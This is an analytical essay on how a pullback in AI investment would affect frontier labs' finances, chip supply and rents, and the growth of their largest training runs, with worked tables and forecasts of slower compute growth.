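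OpenAI still roughly tripled its compute budget in 2026 and trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. The $1.4 trillion was mostly for later years, so cutting it by more than half had little effect on the next run, though the cut may limit the runs of 2028 and 2029. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and wasn't short of cash at the time, so the episode shows more about how a lab trims its plans than about how it would handle a cash shortage.

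OpenAI also depends on suppliers' guarantees. Nvidia had considered backing as much as $250 billion of commitments for a data centre in Ohio, but reduced its initial guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the final agreement covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts at a campus planned for 8 gigawatts. OpenAI may still build the rest, but will need to find a backer for it.

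### If customers spend less

Customers can cut their spending much faster than labs can cut theirs. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude. Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but others can spend less by using Claude less. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so cuts by one or two of them could show up in the next quarter's results.

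The effect on training depends on why revenue falls. If customers use the models less, chips become available and research may gain compute for a few quarters, as in Amodei's account. If customers use the models just as much but pay less, the chips stay busy and the lab has less money. Price cuts are plausible, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026 and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

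Anthropic would find it hard to survive a spending pullback by giving up training. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, though some of the customers using those models would have stayed with an older Claude if there had been no new one.

How long Anthropic could last can be estimated from its commitments. It owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year after the first year. Its other costs were running at about $22 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a one-off charge that didn't use cash. With no new funding and no cancelled contracts, its money would run out at about these dates:

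| Revenue from October 2026 | Starting with $132 billion | Starting with $213 billion, after the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | Spring 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Halves to $34 billion a year | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |

The dates are rough, because payments won't be even and some other costs would fall along with revenue. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts in spring 2027 would add about six months to the worst case. Still, Anthropic would have at least a year and a half to train on chips it had to pay for anyway. It would presumably start renegotiating long before it ran out of money.

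The table also shows that Anthropic could get into trouble even if its revenue doesn't fall. It needs about $138 billion in revenue a year, twice its current pace, to cover $116 billion of commitments and $22 billion of other costs. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Revenue a quarter below that forecast would still be enough.

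Amodei described a much riskier version of this bet in an interview reported by Fortune (2026). If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute because it expected revenue to reach $1 trillion, and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. A 20% error would be enough because the lab would have to commit to the compute a year or two before it knew what its revenue would be. Buying too little also has a cost, as Anthropic's short-term rentals show.

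If customers spent less, the other two kinds of pullback would probably follow, as investors saw less reason to fund the labs and cloud companies ordered fewer chips. The International Monetary Fund has described a similar combination, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives.

### What a glut would do to rents

When cloud companies order fewer chips but customers still want AI, chips stay scarce and expensive to rent. If customers or the labs drop out while data centres keep opening, there could be a glut of chips, and rental prices would fall.

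Rents could fall a long way because owners have already paid for the chips. A gigawatt that rents for $10–15 billion a year costs only about $0.9 billion a year to operate. An owner without a tenant is better off accepting $3 billion a year than leaving the site idle, even though that rent would never repay the cost of building it. Most owners would hold out for more, and long contracts would keep many chips off the market, so rents wouldn't necessarily fall close to the operating cost.

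Defaults would push rents down further. In Epoch AI's model, a new one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including $5.8 billion for the computing equipment. If lenders seized that equipment and sold it for a third of its original price, the new owner's yearly cost would be about $4.6 billion, assuming the chips had most of their working life left. The owner could then charge half the old rent and still make a profit. Google's TPUs might sell especially cheaply, because fewer companies can use them than Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA says this makes them riskier to re-lease.

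If rents halved, a run like GPT-6 Astra's would cost $0.25–1 billion instead of $0.5–2 billion. A lab with cash and few commitments would benefit most. A lab with a fixed five-year lease would keep paying the old price while a rival trained the same model for half as much. Minimum-spending contracts such as Amazon's might be less of a burden, because if contract prices followed the market, a lab could get more chips for the same money.

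A glut wouldn't necessarily make the largest runs easy, though. They need 100,000 or more chips with fast connections between them, and the cheap, idle chips might be spread across many smaller sites. Those chips would be more useful for experiments and for serving customers.

### Labs inside Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs don't need to find lenders or customers of their own. If people lost interest in chatbots but companies kept buying adverts, Google and Meta could go on paying for frontier training for years.

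An internal lab's protection from a pullback depends on its parent's willingness to pay, and the lab has no take-or-pay contract to hold the parent to. If executives decided the chips would be more useful for search or recommendations, they could reassign them within weeks. A recession that hurt advertising could also lead to cuts at the lab, even if its models were doing well.

The parent companies also depend on investors. In June 2026, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

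Google is also financially exposed to Anthropic. It owns shares in the company, guarantees some of its data centre rents and expects at least $121.3 billion from it by 2033. In spring 2026, Anthropic's contract made up more than 40% of the cloud revenue that Google's customers had promised but not yet paid. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose money on all three, but it would also have a large number of TPUs that no customer was using. DeepMind could then have more chips to train on, even though Google would have less money.

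## Calculating what a pullback would do to the largest runs

A cut in capital spending slows the growth of the world's stock of AI chips. A lab can compensate by renting a larger share of that stock or by using more of its own compute for final training runs. Both options have limits, and we can roughly estimate when a lab would reach them.

### How fast the installed base would grow

Suppose installed compute has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, so that 67 of every 100 units now running are new. Suppose also that companies retire no chips and start using new ones in the year they pay for them, and that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI.

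If spending stays flat, the money that bought 67 units last year buys 67 × 1.3 = 87 units next year, and the base grows from 100 to 187. The year after, the same money buys 67 × 1.3² = 113 units, and the base reaches 299. If companies instead halve their spending and keep it there, they add 43 units and then 56.

| Capital spending | Added in year 1 | Base after year 1 | Added in year 2 | Base after year 2 | Growth of the base |
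|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 147 | 247 | 326 | 573 | 2.5 times, then 2.3 |
| Stays flat | 87 | 187 | 113 | 299 | 1.9 times, then 1.6 |
| Halves and stays there | 43 | 143 | 56 | 200 | 1.4 times in each year |

The top row roughly matches the recent trend, since Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending is growing about 70% a year. Yearly additions grow 2.2-fold in that row, but Bogaart and colleagues find that actual additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the calculation may slightly understate how much compute the money buys. One likely reason is that companies have been putting a larger share of their capital spending into AI chips.

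The base keeps growing even when spending halves, but more slowly each year. At any constant level of spending, its growth rate approaches 30% a year, the rate at which chips improve.

Changing the assumptions makes less difference than one might expect:

| Changed assumption | Growth with flat spending, years 1 and 2 | Growth with halved spending, years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9, 1.6 | 1.4, 1.4 |
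| The base had grown 2.6-fold instead of tripling | 1.8, 1.6 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| A dollar buys no more compute than the year before | 1.7, 1.4 | 1.33, 1.25 |
| Owners retire 10% of the base each year | 1.8, 1.5 | 1.3, 1.3 |

The third row matters most at present because higher memory prices have been offsetting the gains from better chips. A pullback would probably lower memory prices again, since AI data centres are the main reason they rose. Chip retirement matters little while two-thirds of the chips are less than a year old.

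The calculation leaves out the delay between paying for a site and using it, so it places the effects of a pullback too early. If spending fell at the start of 2027, "year 1" might be 2028.

If the largest run keeps the same length and the same share of the world's chips, it grows as fast as the installed base. Over two years, it would triple if spending stayed flat and double if spending halved. Either would be far slower than the old trend of four- to fivefold growth a year, which would make the run 16 to 25 times larger in two years.

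But OpenAI's largest run has not kept up with that trend. In the roughly two years between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, its chip time grew only three- to fourfold (from 185 million H100-hours to 540–720 million), or somewhat more if Astra's post-training was long. Flat spending would support about the same growth over the next two years. OpenAI's runs grew that slowly even while the industry's spending nearly tripled.

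Anthropic's runs are apparently smaller still. On 4 December the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million, which is under 4% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Mythos may be an exception, since Dylan Patel's figure of up to 200 megawatts for two months would allow about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a worldwide shortage of chips clearly did not determine the size of most Claude models.

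### How far a lab can shift its own compute

Final runs take roughly 10–25% of research compute at the companies for which estimates exist. This calculation assumes a lab could raise that share to 50% and keep the other half for experiments and synthetic data. The 50% is a guess. A lab that copies others' methods might go higher, and a lab exploring new ones might harm itself at a share well below 50%.

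Going from 10% to 50% makes the final runs five times larger. To see how much ordinary growth this replaces, divide logarithms:

**years of growth replaced = log(increase from reallocation) ÷ log(normal growth per year)**

A fivefold increase takes exactly one year at fivefold yearly growth. The last column of the table assumes a doubling every year, which is close to OpenAI's rate between GPT-4.5 and Astra.

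| What the lab does | Final runs grow by | Growth replaced at 4–5 times a year | Growth replaced at 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises final runs from 10% to 50% of research compute | 5 times | 12–14 months | 28 months |
| Raises final runs from 25% to 50% | 2 times | 5–6 months | 12 months |
| Moves all customer-serving compute to research (Anthropic, early 2026) | at most 1.5 times | 3–4 months | 7 months |

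The bottom row comes from Anthropic's accounts, in which training, research and internal use already took at least 66% of compute. Giving those uses all the remaining compute would multiply their total by about 1.5 (100 ÷ 66). This is an upper limit, because it would leave Anthropic without any revenue. Taking half of the customers' compute would increase the total for those uses by only about a quarter.

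A lab that wants its final runs to keep growing has to shift more compute to them every year, because each shift raises their size only once. The next table shows the share of research compute that final runs would need in order to grow 4.5-fold a year. It assumes that they start at 10% and that the lab's research compute grows as fast as the world's installed base.

| Capital spending | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | Share reaches 50% after about |
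|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 10% | 18% | 35% | 2.5 years |
| Stays flat | 10% | 24% | 68% | 1.7 years |
| Halves and stays there | 10% | 31% | 101% | 1.4 years |

If spending stays flat, the share rises by a factor of 4.5 ÷ 1.87 = 2.4 in the first year, from 10% to 24%. A lab that starts at 25% would need 60% after that year, which is already over the limit.

In the top row, growth of 4.5-fold a year reaches the limit in two and a half years even if the boom continues, because the number of chips in the world isn't growing that fast. A pullback brings the date forward by about a year.

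Keeping a run at its present size is far easier. A lab that gives final runs 10% of its research compute could lose 80% of that compute and still do the same runs with half of what was left. A lab that gives them 25% could lose half its research compute and do the same. None of the pullbacks in the tables reduces existing compute, though a lab that couldn't pay for the chips it rents might lose them while the world's total kept rising.

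A run that takes 10% of a year's research compute and lasts four months uses 30% of the research chips during that time. Making it five times larger in the same four months would take 150% of them, so the lab would have to lengthen the run. It would take six months on all the research chips, or nine months, about the longest that makes economic sense, on two-thirds of them. Experiments would almost stop during the run, and the team planning the next model would have few new results to work from when it ended.

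### Taking chips from the rest of the industry

Labs can also increase their compute faster than the world's stock of AI chips grows by renting chips that other companies use now. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the labs' compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold, as in Epoch's illustration, a 20% share would become about 80% within five years. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI want more chips too, so this source of growth could run out sooner.

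After a pullback, the largest runs would run out of room to grow much sooner. If the two labs kept quadrupling each year while spending stayed flat, their share would rise from 20% to 43% in the first year (20 × 4 ÷ 1.87) and pass 100% before the end of the second. All five frontier labs together probably have 40–44% at the end of 2026, which by the same calculation would rise to 86–94% after one year.

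The practical ceiling is lower than 100%. At the end of 2025, Google's search and advertising, Meta's recommendation systems and Chinese companies used roughly 3 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI can't easily rent any of those. Much of the remainder is under long contracts, and buying out the tenants costs money. Epoch AI thinks the two labs' expansion was the most likely cause of the increase of about 30% in GPU rents in early 2026.

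The effect of a pullback on the largest runs depends on which companies lose funding. If investors abandon smaller AI companies but customers stay with the big labs, the smaller companies' chips come onto the market just when OpenAI and Anthropic want them. If the big labs run short of money, they may be unable to afford the chips even at low prices.

Once the labs' share stops rising, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if world purchases of compute grow fourfold too. With chips improving by 30% a year, spending would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or some 8% of world output. Epoch AI says, more cautiously, that spending would have to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

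So fourfold growth will end with or without a crash. The labs' own plans allow for a little slowing. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in the previous two years. Better chips would make its computing power grow faster than that. Epoch AI stresses that a slowdown in compute wouldn't stop progress, since companies can train new models on a fixed stock of chips.

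### Getting enough chips in one place

The arithmetic so far treats all chips as interchangeable, which they aren't for a large pretraining run. The chips in such a run all train one model and have to combine their changes to its weights after every step. Cables inside a data centre can carry that much data quickly, but links between distant sites are much slower. Chips that a lab frees by stopping experiments in Ohio may therefore be of little use to a run in Texas.

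*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers some 500 systems and counts chips as one system only if they are on a single continuous campus. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, assuming 40% utilisation. The required performance grew 3.4-fold a year and the systems' performance grew threefold, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single campus was therefore big enough for the largest runs throughout the period, although the lab doing the run didn't always have access to the biggest campus.

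The same data suggest that single-site runs are more exposed to a pullback than the world's total compute. Performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold, consistent with the 30% used above. If a company spends as much on its next flagship campus as on its last and opens it a year later, the new one will be only 30% more powerful. If it spends half as much, the new campus will have 65% of the old one's performance, and the lab would do better to keep using the old one.

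New chips add to the world's installed base wherever they are installed, but a new campus in another state doesn't enlarge the one where a lab does its largest runs. With flat spending, the installed base would nearly double in a year, while the largest site would grow by a third. Companies can narrow this gap by expanding existing sites, as SpaceXAI is doing at Colossus 2, if the local grid can supply the power. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past trends continued, and they expect power to be the main obstacle.

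OpenAI has room for much larger runs at Abilene for now, since Astra used only about a quarter of the site's 400,000 chips. A nine-month run on all of them would use 9–12 times Astra's chip time. That's enough for about a year and a half of growth at the old pace, or more than three years if the largest run only doubles annually. But OpenAI would have to move any work the other 300,000 chips would otherwise do elsewhere.

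Anthropic had less room at the end of 2025. Its largest site, Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, had about 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents. If research took 60% of the company's compute, half of a year's research compute would equal about 360,000 H100-equivalents running all year. Rainier alone would need eight to nine months to do that much work, which again is close to the longest sensible run. The 50% limit assumed earlier is therefore about the most that one site could have delivered.

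Pilz and colleagues expect companies to get around the power limits by spreading runs over several sites. Reinforcement learning should be the easiest part to spread, because a distant data centre can produce the model's attempts and send back text, which is comparatively little data. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a final run, the single-site limit should matter less. Pretraining is harder to spread, and a lab planning to do so during a pullback would need to pay for fast links between campuses as well as the chips.

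### Forecasts of what a crash would do

Writers disagree about how much an AI crash would slow frontier AI, mostly because they make different assumptions about investment.

Benjamin Todd, who has written about the chance of a crash in AI stocks, thinks share prices could collapse without a large fall in investment, because the hyperscalers' revenues don't rise and fall much with the economy. In that case the top row of the first table still applies, and training changes little. Todd now finds this scenario less plausible than when he first wrote about it, because borrowing pays for more of the building than it used to and capital spending has become much larger relative to revenue. The negative cash flow at Alphabet and Meta supports his doubts, since a company can ignore its share price for a while only if it can pay for data centres without borrowing.

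Todd also points out that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of growth, so the effects of a cut might not appear for a couple of years, by which time new advances could have attracted fresh money. The size of the effect depends on how long the pullback lasts. If spending halves for one year and then returns to its old level, the installed base after two years is 256 units, 14% less than the 299 it would have reached with flat spending. If spending stays halved, the loss is a third.

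One of Todd's readers expected a much sharper slowdown. The reader argued that AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and in the number of people working on AI, that both depend on exponential growth in investment, and that a burst bubble would end all of this growth at once. Todd agreed that AI capabilities would advance much more slowly if investment in compute fell a long way and stayed low. The reader found the "baked in" point persuasive and came to doubt that less investment and weaker models would keep making each other worse.

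Flat spending would end exponential growth in compute at the old rate, but compute growth would slow less than spending growth. If spending goes from growing 70% a year to not growing at all, growth of the compute base falls from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold in the first year. The shortfall grows later, and by the third year the base has about a third of the compute it would have had if spending had kept growing.

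A milder forecast is that a burst bubble would leave the largest runs of about 2031 with up to three times less compute than they would otherwise get. Whether a factor of three is mild depends on what would have happened without the crash:

| Growth in spending without a crash | Base after five years of flat spending | Base after five years of halved spending |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 2.5 times smaller than without a crash | 4.4 times smaller |
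| 70% a year | 7 times smaller | 13 times smaller |

Growth of 70% a year for five years would take spending from $1 trillion to about $14 trillion, so the upper row is the more sensible comparison unless AI transforms the economy first. In that row, the two kinds of pullback differ by a factor of three. People who expect the boom to continue at this rate will think a crash makes a far bigger difference, because they are comparing it with a future in which spending is much higher.

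The milder forecast also assumes that at least one strong company survives with revenue of $40–80 billion a year, enough for 2–4 gigawatts of training and the same amount for inference. Anthropic alone was taking in $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so the assumption looks less bold than it did when OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, though Anthropic's existing commitments would leave it less free to choose how to spend the money. Astra's 100,000 chips needed about 0.2 gigawatts, so a lab that put even 2 gigawatts into a single run in 2030 would use ten times as much power, with better chips.

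### Smaller runs and slower progress

Slower growth in the largest runs need not slow AI progress by the same amount. The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's figures for *pretraining loss*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's own test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, and its latest models are below 0.8.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives a plausible range of four to ten times, and measures of what the models can do showed no acceleration of that size.

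Larger runs must explain part of this sharp turn, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI's runs have grown slowly since GPT-4.5. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the work. The curve could also be misleading, because the test set is small and consists of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

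Loss also misses whatever a lab gains after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Radar Digital gives his examples, in which labs made better models without better pretraining runs. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 to its 137.

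Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms and that progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, because AI is taking over more of the research (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He adds that compute is still an important foundation. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its experience may not apply to them.

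Better algorithms come largely from the experiments that a lab would cut to enlarge its final runs. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps as much as raising final runs from 25% to 50% of research compute, and the lab can use it in every later run.
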